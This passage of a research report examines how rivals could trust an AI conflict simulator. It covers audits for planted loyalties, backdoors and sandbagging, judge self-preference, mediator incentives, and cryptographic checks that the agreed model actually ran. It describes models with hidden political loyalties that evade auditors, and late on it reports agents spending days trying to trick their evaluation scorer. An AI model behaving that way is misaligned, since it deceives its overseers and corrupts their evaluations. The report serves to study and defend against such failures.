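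In one of the behaviours, which closely resembles a simulator favouring one side, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When the auditor instead had the model write the users' side of many conversations, the model repeatedly wrote users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

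Lamerton and Roger tested a more dangerous loyalty. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme action, but only if the user already held extreme views and the action would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 2.5 per cent of the others. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never exposed the loyalty with any of five standard questioning techniques, even if they knew what kind of user triggered it. With the name, the most successful technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts on one model. Against models trained mostly on ordinary conversations, no technique worked more than about 3 per cent of the time.

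Two rivals have an advantage here because they know a biased simulator would favour one of them, but they don't know what condition triggers the bias. If they find a likely condition, they can run a version of the exchange test by substituting other names. When Lamerton and Roger did this, the model showed the loyalty in 18 per cent of attempts with the real politician and in 4 to 8 per cent with four others.

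Reading the training data was more effective. An AI monitor rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each data set were. When one in eight conversations was planted, seven of the 100 received the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When one in 32 was planted, three received the highest rating, and one of those was planted. A single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, though other research suggests that a careful attacker could write training data that looks innocent.

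Auditors can also wrongly accuse an honest simulator. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditing team had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer reliably restored full performance, but rivals could not do this, because they have no correct answer to the question of who would win their war.

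An audit that finds no bias still has some value if false alarms are rare. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the simulator is biased. Suppose also that the audit would never flag a fair simulator as biased, and would detect a real bias at one of the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured.

| Chance of finding a real bias | Suspicion after the audit finds nothing |
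|---|---|
| 22.2% (hardest models) | 16% |
| 35.5% (conversation only) | 14% |
| 58.0% (best tool) | 9.5% |

In the earlier example, where a rival expected 0.7 and received a verdict of 0.4, the agreement survived only if the rival's suspicion beforehand was at most one in seven (14.3 per cent). A good audit could bring that suspicion well below the limit, but an audit of a model from the hardest group would leave it above. These success rates come from language models with deliberately planted habits, so they are only a rough guide to how well an audit of a conflict simulator would work.

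### Many reviewers and tuned inputs

Publishing the simulator lets more people check it for flaws. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent reviewers will spot it. The gain is smaller if they use the same methods and overlook the same things. A rival that finds a flaw in its own favour will probably keep quiet about it, so the simulator needs a capable reviewer on each side. Publishing it to the whole world also adds reviewers with no stake in the verdict, which could help a weaker rival that can't examine the simulator by itself.

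Each rival can also test a published simulator without asking the builder's permission or revealing what it is checking for. It can try invented forces, look for thresholds that leave out its own units, and swap the two sides as often as it likes. If it has to send its questions to the builder, the builder can see which tests it is running and could prepare answers that pass them.

The drawback of publishing the simulator is that both rivals can tune their inputs to it. Suppose it uses the formula that gives chips a weight of 0.6. The first side has 70,000 chips, the second has 30,000, and either country can cheaply buy 10,000 worn-out chips that would be useless in a war.

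| Who buys the chips | First country's share of chips | Change in its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First country only | 72.7% | +1.6 points |
| Second country only | 63.6% | −3.8 points |
| Both | 66.7% | −2.0 points |

The second country gains more from each chip because it starts with fewer. Neither country has lied, and inspectors who counted the chips would confirm every figure. But the verdict no longer matches the odds of a real war, and both countries have spent money on scrap.

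A rival can also tune how it describes the forces it already has. If there are 20 defensible descriptions and the simulator's verdicts on them vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the best one gains about 3.7 points on average. A trained network is more exposed to this than a simple formula. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that adversarial examples, which are slight changes to an input that cause large changes in the output, are widespread in trained classifiers. They occur even in networks that nobody has tampered with, and a rival that has the weights can search for them on its own computers.

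Keeping the simulator secret would make it harder for the rivals to tailor their inputs to it, but would also stop them from checking it for bias. Publishing it only after the inputs are sealed reduces this conflict. The builder first fixes the simulator without seeing either side's inputs. Each rival then submits a sealed description of its forces, and the builder publishes the simulator for testing on invented cases. Neither rival can then revise its description to suit the model, but both can work out roughly what verdict to expect. They therefore have to commit to accepting the verdict before the simulator is published, and agree in advance which test failures would release them from that commitment.

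That last condition is difficult to write. The rivals can easily agree to cancel the deal if the simulator fails the exchange test. But if the first country opens the simulator and finds a weight of 0.2 on chips, it has a real grievance even though the simulator passed the test. Any clause loose enough to cover that grievance would also let a rival escape an honest verdict it disliked. Sealed descriptions also don't stop a rival that learned the formula years earlier from collecting worn-out chips to raise its score. To prevent that, the rivals would have to count things that are hard to acquire without becoming stronger, such as working chips with the electricity to run them.

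## When can a third party be trusted to supply the simulator?

Rivals who distrust each other's simulators could get one from a third party with no stake in their dispute. Many writers on mediation would approve. Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, thought an honest broker had to be neutral above all. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator should not be neutral when telling one side how ready the other is to fight, which is one of a mediator's main tasks. A conflict simulator does something similar, so the argument bears on who should supply it, although the evidence comes from human diplomacy.

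Haig sent an envoy to warn the Argentine ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Serbia. According to a Russian source, the Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd's explanation is that Russia sided with Serbia and would not have urged a concession that Serbia did not need to make, whereas Haig admitted that he sympathised with the British. (Kydd also cites a scholar who doubts that Russia still sided with Milosevic or that the threat of invasion mattered much.)

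### Why a peacemaker has a reason to lie

Kydd's model has two players and a mediator. If the territory is worth 100 and the other values come from his figures, the first player holds 60 and would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war for all of it. War would cost the first player 30. The second player's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only the second player knows it. The first player proposes a division, and the second accepts it or fights.

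War is worth 60 to the second player, minus the cost of fighting. If that cost is below 20, the player would rather fight than keep the 40 it has now. There is a 50 per cent chance that the cost is above 20.

The first player could avoid war for certain by keeping only 40. If it tries to keep more, say x, the second player fights with probability (x − 40)/40, and a war is worth only 40 − 30 = 10 to the first player. Its expected payoff is therefore

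x × (80 − x)/40 + 10 × (x − 40)/40,

which is highest at x = 45. Without a mediator, then, the first player keeps 45 and war breaks out 12.5 per cent of the time.

The mediator receives a signal about whether the second player's cost is high (above 20) or low. The signal is wrong 40 per cent of the time, so a high-cost signal raises the chance that the cost is high from 50 to 60 per cent, and a low-cost signal lowers it to 40. She then reports a signal to the first player, which cannot check whether she is lying. The table shows what happens if the first player believes her.

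| Signal she received | What she tells the first player | First player keeps | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | High cost (true) | 50 | 20% |
| High cost | Low cost (false) | 41.7 | 3.3% |
| Low cost | Low cost (true) | 41.7 | 5% |
| Low cost | High cost (false) | 50 | 30% |

A mediator who only wants peace will always say that the opponent's cost is low, meaning that the opponent is ready to fight, because saying so makes war less likely whichever signal she received. The first player knows this, so it learns nothing from her and goes back to keeping 45.

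### How partisan a useful mediator must be

Kydd calls a mediator "biased" if the mediator wants one side to get better terms. This report has so far used "bias" to mean an error in the verdict, so "partisan" is a clearer word for such a mediator.

Suppose the mediator gains m for each unit the first player ends up with, and loses 30 if there is a war. She cares only about peace if m is 0, and has the same preferences as the first player if m is 1.

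After a high-cost signal, the first player can expect 48 units of territory if the mediator is honest and about 41.6 if she lies. Honesty also makes war 16.7 percentage points more likely, which lowers her expected utility by 5. The extra territory is worth 6.4m to her, so she tells the truth only if m is at least about 0.78. After a low-cost signal, lying would get the first player 47 units instead of 41.6, but it would make war 25 percentage points more likely and lower her expected utility by 7.5. She tells the truth only if m is below about 1.38. A mediator above that limit, whom Kydd calls "more royalist than the king", would lie to win the first player more territory.

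The first player can therefore believe a mediator who cares about its territory nearly as much as the player does, or somewhat more, but not one who is neutral or favors its opponent.

With these numbers, mediation does not make war less likely, although Kydd says the model shows that it does. The two signals are equally common, so an honest mediator leaves the average chance of war unchanged at 12.5 per cent, midway between 20 and 5 per cent. On average, the first player gains about 0.4 units from her mediation and the second loses about 0.6. The argument about who is credible does not depend on these results.

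Kydd also thinks good mediators are rare. A useful one has to side with one party and know a lot about the other, but people who know the other party well often come to sympathise with it. Haig's long association with the British let him judge them but made him useless to the Argentines.

### Replies from other models and from the record

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, built a similar model and concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than partisan ones. Much of the disagreement with Kydd comes from definitions. Rauchhaus calls a mediator impartial if her preferred settlement lies between the two settlements under consideration, whereas Kydd's neutral mediator has no preferred settlement. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) points out that the two results need not conflict, and that a mediator who cares only about avoiding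 war is ineffective in both models.

Rauchhaus also looked at SHERFACS, a database of international disputes that ranks third parties' partiality on a five-point scale. Impartial mediators did better there too, and mediation outperformed other kinds of intervention, including coercion. But Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than partisan ones.

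Such records are hard to interpret because the parties choose whom to accept. Suppose neutral and partisan mediators are equally good, settling 70 per cent of easy disputes and 30 per cent of hard ones. If neutral mediators handle 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, they settle 62 out of 100. If partisan mediators get the opposite mix, they settle 38. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper about this kind of selection, finds that when the parties' private information matters a lot, they accept a partisan mediator as long as she is not too partisan, and she can then be as effective as a neutral one. She recommends a larger share for the side she favours and compensates the other with a better chance of peace.

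A more basic objection is that Kydd and Rauchhaus both assume the mediator already has some information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask what happens if she learns only what the parties tell her. In their example, war would cost the first country 10 and the second either 10 or 50, with equal probability. The first country's best demand is one that the second will accept only if its cost is 50, so there is a 50 per cent chance of war. If the second country's cost is 50, it would gain 40 by convincing the mediator that its cost is 10. It will therefore claim that its cost is 10, so she has nothing reliable to pass on.

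Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds whatever the mediator's preferences and the procedure, if the parties can always choose war and are uncertain about each other's costs, resolve or valuation of the prize. When they reanalysed the SHERFACS data, they found that mediators who only passed on information, without an outside source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also report Savun's finding that mediators are more effective when they have good outside information. In 1990, for example, the American envoy Robert Gates showed Indian and Pakistani leaders intelligence and war-gaming results suggesting that neither side would gain from a war.

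Even an independent supplier needs inspectors, sensors or public records to check what the rivals declare. Checking is feasible for claims about factories and chips, but much harder for claims about what an AI agent would be willing to lose in a war.

### When a mediator has to reassure both sides

Kydd's first model has the mediator advising only one player. In *The Honest Broker* she advises both, and each has to decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 1. A player that cheats while the other cooperates gets b, which only that player knows, and the player it cheats loses a. If both cheat, each gets 0. A player that expects the other to cooperate with probability θ will cooperate only if

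b ≤ 1 − a(1 − θ)/θ.

With a = 0.2, the limit on b is 0.95 if θ is 0.8, but only 0.2 if θ is 0.2. The mediator can therefore change what the players do by telling each how trustworthy the other is.

A mediator can be honest with both players only if she would rather see the agreement fail than see either side cheat the other. A mediator who prefers a moderate settlement may well feel this way, as long as she is not too averse to war. If she only wants the players to cooperate, she will vouch for anyone. If she favours one player, she can be honest with it about its opponent, but she will always encourage the opponent to cooperate. Partisanship does harm in this setting, and Kydd concludes that unbiased mediators are best at building trust.

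A mediator who mildly favors one side may still be honest to protect her reputation. Kydd considers a mediator who works for a series of disputants and loses all future work if someone she vouched for later cheats. The prospect of more work can keep her honest unless she is strongly partisan.

A simulator supplier could not build a reputation for accuracy in the same way, because no war follows to test the simulator's verdict. It could still lose customers if someone caught it tampering. Reputation therefore gives the supplier a reason not to rig the random draw or alter the files, but much less reason to make sure the simulator gives chips the right weight.

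### What changes if the mediator is a program

In a footnote, Kydd discusses mechanism design, a branch of economics in which a central "mediator" receives messages from the parties and issues instructions. He objects that this mediator is an automaton without preferences or beliefs. To keep the parties honest, it sometimes has to let a conflict happen even when it has enough information to prevent one, and no human mediator who wants peace would do that.

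An example shows why it would be necessary. Suppose each of two rivals is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the rival itself knows which. The stake is 100 and war costs each side 15. Equal sides have an even chance of winning, and a strong side beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time. A strong rival expects 55 from war on average, which rules out a guarantee of peace, as in the earlier bargaining example. A program could follow this rule instead:

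| What the rivals report | What the program orders |
|---|---|
| Both weak | A 50–50 split |
| One strong, one weak | 72 to the strong side, 28 to the weak |
| Both strong | War 80 per cent of the time, otherwise a 50–50 split |

A strong rival gets 55 on average, the same as it would get from war. A weak one gets 39 if it tells the truth. If it pretends to be strong, it also gets 39, because the 72 it wins from weak opponents offsets what it loses in wars against strong ones. Neither gains by lying, and war happens 20 per cent of the time.

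A human mediator would struggle to apply the last row. When both sides have reported that they are strong, she knows that an even split would give each of them 50 and war only 35. But if she proposes the split, weak rivals will learn to call themselves strong. A program will carry out the rule regardless. However, the rivals can infer from an order to fight that both of them are strong, and they would then prefer to split the stake themselves. They therefore have to bind themselves to the order in advance, as with any other verdict.

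Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, studies a mediator who has committed to a publicly known plan for passing on information. The parties can trust her even if the plan favours one of them, because she cannot change what she says to suit her own interests. The plan may deliberately blur what the informed party tells her, which gives that party less reason to hide the truth. For most parameter values in his model, it makes no difference whom the plan favours. But if the parties' interests are far apart and the informed party is unlikely to have a reason to lie, only a plan that favours the uninformed party works, because one designed to protect the informed party would pass on nothing.

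Salamanca also finds that refusing a mediator can reveal what type of party is refusing, if only one type would do so. A rival that rejects a simulator because it counts drones gives the other side reason to think the rival has few of them, so the rival may prefer to accept a simulator it dislikes.

A fixed program that both rivals have inspected comes close to Kydd's automaton. Fey and Ramsay note that a mediator who knows the parties' private information and does not care whether they fight can secure peace by telling the truth. A program is indifferent by default, but the people or AI systems that build and operate it may care a great deal whether the rivals fight, which would give them an incentive to mislead.

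Suppose a builder would be blamed for a war and wants only to prevent one. Each rival would lose 10 by going to war. The first rival puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and the second puts that chance at 0.5. If the builder knows this, it can write a simulator that returns 0.6, which both rivals will accept even if they give the verdict no weight. The builder has the same reason to do this whether the true chance is 0.45 or 0.75. Rivals who understand the builder's motives will therefore learn nothing from the verdict, though they may still find it a convenient compromise.

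The problem arises when the rivals disagree more. If the first puts its chance at 0.8, it needs a verdict of at least 0.7, while the second will accept no more than 0.6. No verdict can satisfy both if they disregard it as evidence about the odds. If they trusted the simulator enough to give its verdict half the weight in their revised estimates, the first would accept 0.6 or more and the second 0.7 or less, so an honest verdict of 0.65 would keep the peace. Rivals have little reason to give that trust to a builder known to want peace above all else, so such a builder is least useful where they most need a simulator.

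The rivals can partly protect themselves by having the builder finish the simulator before it learns about their dispute or their estimates. They should also insist that the operator announce one verdict to both of them, because an operator that reported to them privately could tell each that the other was stronger.

### Should each rival have its own auditor?

Two rivals may not need a third party they both trust. In Kydd's first model, a mediator who shares the first player's interests can be honest with that player. Each rival could likewise appoint an auditor that shares its interests, and they could use the simulator if both auditors approve it. The first rival's auditor has reason to report any bias against its client, and reason not to invent one, because a false alarm could lead to a war the client would rather avoid.

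A partisan auditor's approval will not reassure the other side, because the auditor can be honest only with its own side. That does not matter if the other side has its own auditor. This arrangement requires less trust than a single neutral auditor, but it has other weaknesses. One is that either auditor can wrongly reject a fair simulator. If each does so 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will reject it 19 per cent of the time. An auditor that cares more about its client's territory than the client does will reject too many simulators, just as an overzealous mediator would encourage her side to demand too much.

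A rival could also invent a flaw to get better terms. The two sides can limit this by agreeing to count only flaws that the other auditor can reproduce, such as a pair of inputs on which the simulator fails the exchange test. But this rule would also exclude a backdoor that an auditor suspects and cannot demonstrate, and it might exclude a slanted weight on chips. A weaker rival may also lack a capable auditor and have to rely on an outside one, which raises the question of who pays.

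### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Highly polluting plants had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so the auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

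The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

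Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Many ordinary auditors had reported figures just inside the limit, as the results for particles in the air show:

| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
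| Independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The plants in the reformed system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, which suggests that the reform changed auditors' incentives and not just the kind of auditor. The researchers cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them together. Auditors still reported too many readings just inside the limit after the reform.

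These results are consistent with the case for partisan auditors, because a Gujarat auditor worked for the plant but had to inform the regulator, whose interests were different, while a rival's own auditor only has to inform the rival that pays it. An auditor that serves both rivals is in the same position as the Gujarat auditors, so neither rival should choose or pay it alone. The rivals could put equal amounts into a fund, draw an auditor by lot from a list both have approved, and fix the fee in advance. They would also have to rule out later payments, since a rich rival could promise the auditor future work.

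Re-checks would need heavy penalties to deter bribery. In the earlier example, a rival that controlled the simulator could gain 10 more units of territory than it would with an honest third party in control, so it would pay an auditor up to 10 to overlook its tampering. If someone re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, the auditor must stand to lose more than 50, half the value of the whole territory. Few auditors have that much to lose. If someone re-checks every audit, a penalty just over 10 is enough.

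Re-checks would also cover less than they did in Gujarat. The engineers there could measure the same chimney again, but a second auditor could only repeat a test for tampering or rerun the simulator on the same inputs.

### A mining model that negotiating states relied on

Governments have sometimes relied on an outside supplier's model even though one of them had commissioned it. At the United Nations conference on the law of the sea (1973 to 1982), states had to settle the financial terms for companies that would mine metals from the deep seabed. The right terms depended on how profitable the mining would be, and the states had no established industry to consult. Tommy Koh, who chaired the negotiations on these terms, reported that the financial experts could not have continued without agreeing on a set of assumptions.

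They found those assumptions in a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A team there prepared the model for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, an American government agency, according to the library record of Nyhart's *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (1978). The United States had its own interest in seabed mining. A guide for businesses by MIT Sea Grant (1978), the university's marine research programme, cited the potential profits and the chance to reduce American dependence on imported strategic minerals.

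Other delegations had some means of checking the model. The team published it in a 240-page report, which MIT Sea Grant (1984) later listed for $10. The model was also deterministic, so anyone who put in the same costs and prices would get the same profits. A delegation that suspected an American slant could dispute a particular cost without judging the honesty of the MIT team.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations in which the parties used models, including this one. It finds that a model can fill several of a mediator's roles if it appears "independent and credible". The model gives the parties a shared basis for testing proposals, and it lets them change position because the figures have convinced them, which is easier than conceding to an opponent. The MIT model evidently appeared independent enough, even though a party to the talks had commissioned it.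 This suggests rivals may care less about who paid for a simulator than about whether they can examine it.

The case is only a partial guide to conflict simulators. The MIT model estimated the profits of an industry from which many countries hoped to benefit, and the delegates used it to explore proposals without agreeing to be bound by its results. Rivals have a stronger reason to look for faults in a model that awards territory to one at the other's expense. Agreement on the model also did not lead every state to accept the treaty. The United States, whose own agency had commissioned the model, rejected the treaty in 1982, as did the United Kingdom, Italy and West Germany. In *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, Bräuninger and König (2000) look for the explanation in what states wanted from the rules for making decisions about the seabed.

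### When the supplier is related to one rival

An AI company or AI system that supplies the simulator may be related to one of the rivals. For example, the supplier's model and the rival may be versions of the same model, or may have learned from much the same data. Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and researchers have found that many of these judges favour answers from related models. Researchers have not measured whether such a relationship would also affect a verdict on a conflict.

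This is easy to mismeasure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by keeping the family that wrote the answers fixed and changing the judge. Its 9,312 judgements involved four families of openly available models, and no model judged its own answers. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, where 50 per cent means winning half of all comparisons.

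| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The more obvious method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, would have shown a bias of 16 points in Qwen and almost none in Yi. Both judges favoured their relatives equally, but Qwen's answers were strong and Yi's were weak. Someone checking a simulator could likewise mistake a rival's real strength for favouritism, or miss favouritism towards a weak rival.

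The models in that study are old by current standards, and other results are less uniform. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. Among models based on Qwen, the judge favoured its relative in nine of 12 pairings. A supplier's model family is therefore a reason to test a simulator for favouritism, but it is not enough to predict the size or even the direction of the bias.

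Hiding the models' names does little to stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of this bias. Awuni and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that judges can more easily predict text from their own model family. Taking this into account reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference, but it would explain why a judge can favour a related model without knowing which model wrote the text.

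If a rival describes its forces in its own words, a simulator from the same model family may favor that description. Swapping the two rivals' names would not reveal this preference, because it would depend on the writing. The rivals could submit numbers in a fixed format instead of prose, or have an unrelated model rewrite both descriptions. They could then check for any remaining preference by giving the same descriptions to simulators from several families and seeing whether each rival does better with a simulator from its own family.

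Awuni and colleagues also found that judges reversed their choice in 55 per cent of cases when the two answers were swapped. This limits the earlier remedy of running a simulator in both orders and averaging the results. The researchers warn that averaging reversed choices produces a tie, which can also hide a real preference for a related model.

The average effect across the four families was 6.7 points. If a verdict shifted by that much, a rival with a cost-to-stake ratio of 0.1 would still accept it, but a rival with a ratio of 0.02 would rather fight. (A preference between two pieces of writing may not turn into an equal shift in the estimated chance of winning, so this is only a rough comparison.)

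The rivals could average the verdicts of two simulators, one from each side's family, but the simulators might not favour their own families equally. If a Gemma simulator favoured the Gemma rival by 8.4 points and a Llama simulator favoured the Llama rival by 3.4, the average would still favour the Gemma rival by about 2.5 points, which is too much at a ratio of 0.02. A simulator from a third family would avoid this, if the rivals can find one that is good enough and unrelated to both.

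A supplier related to one rival can still be useful to that rival. If a Gemma simulator predicts that a Gemma rival would probably lose, the rival has good reason to believe it, much as Serbia had reason to believe Russia. The other rival has just as much reason to doubt a verdict against it. If both rivals belong to the supplier's family, favouritism may largely cancel out, but all three may then share mistaken ideas about how a war would go, and neither rival would be likely to notice.

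## How can both sides know that the agreed simulator is the one that ran?

When Clifton and two co-authors suggested that AI agents could let their rivals inspect copies of them, a reader asked how an agent would know that the copy it received was real. The three writers agreed that the question was important. As far as they knew, no paper on programs that read each other's code explained how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's real code. They had assumed that advanced AIs might solve the practical problems in ways people cannot foresee, but conceded that AIs might also find unforeseeable ways to deceive each other.

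The problem is easier for a simulator. A copy of an agent is true only if it matches the code that controls the agent's forces, and the agent can keep that code where its rival cannot look. A simulator has no hidden original. Both rivals hold the version they approved, so they only need to establish that this version produced the verdict, from the right inputs and with an honest random draw. (Whether it is fair in the first place is a separate question.)

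Buyers of AI services already struggle to know which model they are getting. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites tests of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, in which 11 services gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some may have made mistakes, but a service can also save money by running a cheaper model under the same name, and the operator of a conflict simulator could gain territory by making a similar switch.

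### Fingerprinting the files

Before the run, each rival computes a cryptographic hash of the simulator, a short string derived from its code and weights. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the two hashes match, the rivals hold identical files. Each rival should compute the hash with its own software, because a program supplied by the other side could print the expected hash whatever the file contained.

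The hash has to cover everything that could affect the verdict. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's service for checking language model outputs and recommend it for disputes between parties that distrust each other. Each request fixes the model, the software package, the type of graphics processor (GPU), the driver version, the rules for choosing words and the random seed. The operator signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output, so it cannot change either later without being detected.

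The rivals can seal their inputs in the same way. Each hashes the description of its forces together with a long random string, sends the hash, and reveals the description and the string later. Without the string, a rival that knew the other had at most 100,000 drones could hash every possible count and look for a match.

Matching hashes still leave a gap, because an operator could hash the agreed file and then run a different one.

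### A random draw that neither side controls

If the simulator gives the first country a 0.6 chance of winning, the countries need a random draw that the first country wins six times in ten. Each country secretly picks a digit from 0 to 9, and then they add the two digits. The first country wins if the sum ends in a digit from 0 to 5, and otherwise the second wins. For example, if they pick 7 and 5, the sum is 12, which ends in 2, so the first country wins.

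A country that saw the other's digit first could choose the winner. If the second country saw the 7, it would pick 9 to make 16 and win. Each country therefore sends a hash of its digit, again combined with a long random string, before either reveals anything. A country that picks its own digit at random then knows that all ten results are equally likely, whatever the other does, so it doesn't need to trust its rival or the operator.

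One country has to reveal its digit first, and the other then knows the result before anyone else. If the first reveals a 7 and the second holds a 5, the second knows that it has lost and may refuse to reveal its digit. If a refusal led to a new draw, being able to refuse once would raise the second country's chance of winning from 40 to 64 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), and being able to refuse three times would raise it to 87 per cent.

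If a country automatically lost for failing to reveal its digit in time, it would gain nothing by refusing. But it could also lose the whole territory because its connection failed, and its rival would have a reason to cut the connection. To prevent this, each country could divide its secret among five independent servers so that any three can reconstruct it. Alves and colleagues protect decryption keys with this technique. The countries should exchange hashes before they deposit the pieces, because if the servers leaked one country's digit before the exchange, the other country could choose its own digit to match.

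The same procedure can supply the random seed for a simulator that estimates p by running many imagined wars. With 10,000 wars, the estimate typically varies by about half a percentage point from seed to seed. An operator that secretly tried 100 seeds and kept the most favorable one could shift the estimate by about 1.2 percentage points. The rivals must also seal their inputs before anyone learns the seed, so that neither can tune them to the seed.

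### Repeating the run

Once both sides have revealed their inputs and secret numbers, each can check the operator by running its own copy of the simulator.

If the rivals' own results differ, at least one is wrong, and a referee can find out which without repeating the whole run if both sides have recorded hashes of the simulator's state at every step. In a run of a million steps, the referee first checks whether the two records agree at the halfway point, then keeps halving the range. After about 20 comparisons, it finds the first step at which they differ and recomputes only that step.

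*Verde* (2025) adapts this method, known as refereed delegation, to machine learning. The method needs at least one honest operator, and operators might collude or share a fault, for example because they use the same data centre. Rivals are unlikely to collude, because the verdict must go against one of them. But both rivals might cheat in their own favour, and the referee would then catch only the one whose record went wrong first. With a third operator's record, the referee could check the other rival's record too.

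The referee's software and the records also need protection, because agents may target the scoring system. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the main aim of agents in a breach seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer.

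### Why honest runs can disagree

All of this assumes that honest runs give the same result, and runs of a large neural network often don't. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Storing more digits makes the differences smaller but may not eliminate them, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

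The order changes because servers process several requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPUs divide up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so the same question can get different answers on a busy server and a quiet one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

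In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, even though it always chose the most likely token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

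How much this matters depends on the simulator. If one honest run returns 0.6 and another 0.6000001, the same random draw will give them different outcomes only once in ten million times. But if the simulator is a language model that describes the war before giving its verdict, one changed word could lead it to describe a different war. A simple formula can avoid the problem by using whole numbers, which computers can add exactly in any order.

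Engineers can also make neural networks repeatable by fixing the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with an improved version. Alves and colleagues report that 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs all matched exactly, but no outputs matched between H100s and the older A100s. They also found mismatches caused by faulty memory, so an honest rival could fail the comparison because of a hardware fault.

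Software advertised as repeatable does not always give the same output for the same input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, and one of their own. They varied how the programs grouped requests, divided up the text and reused earlier work, and checked whether the raw outputs matched bit for bit. The table adds up their 784 comparisons for each model. The ranges cover two versions of each repeatable mode.

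| Program | Matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, repeatable mode | 100% | 27–57% |
| SGLang, ordinary mode | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, repeatable mode | 51–100% | 37–43% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

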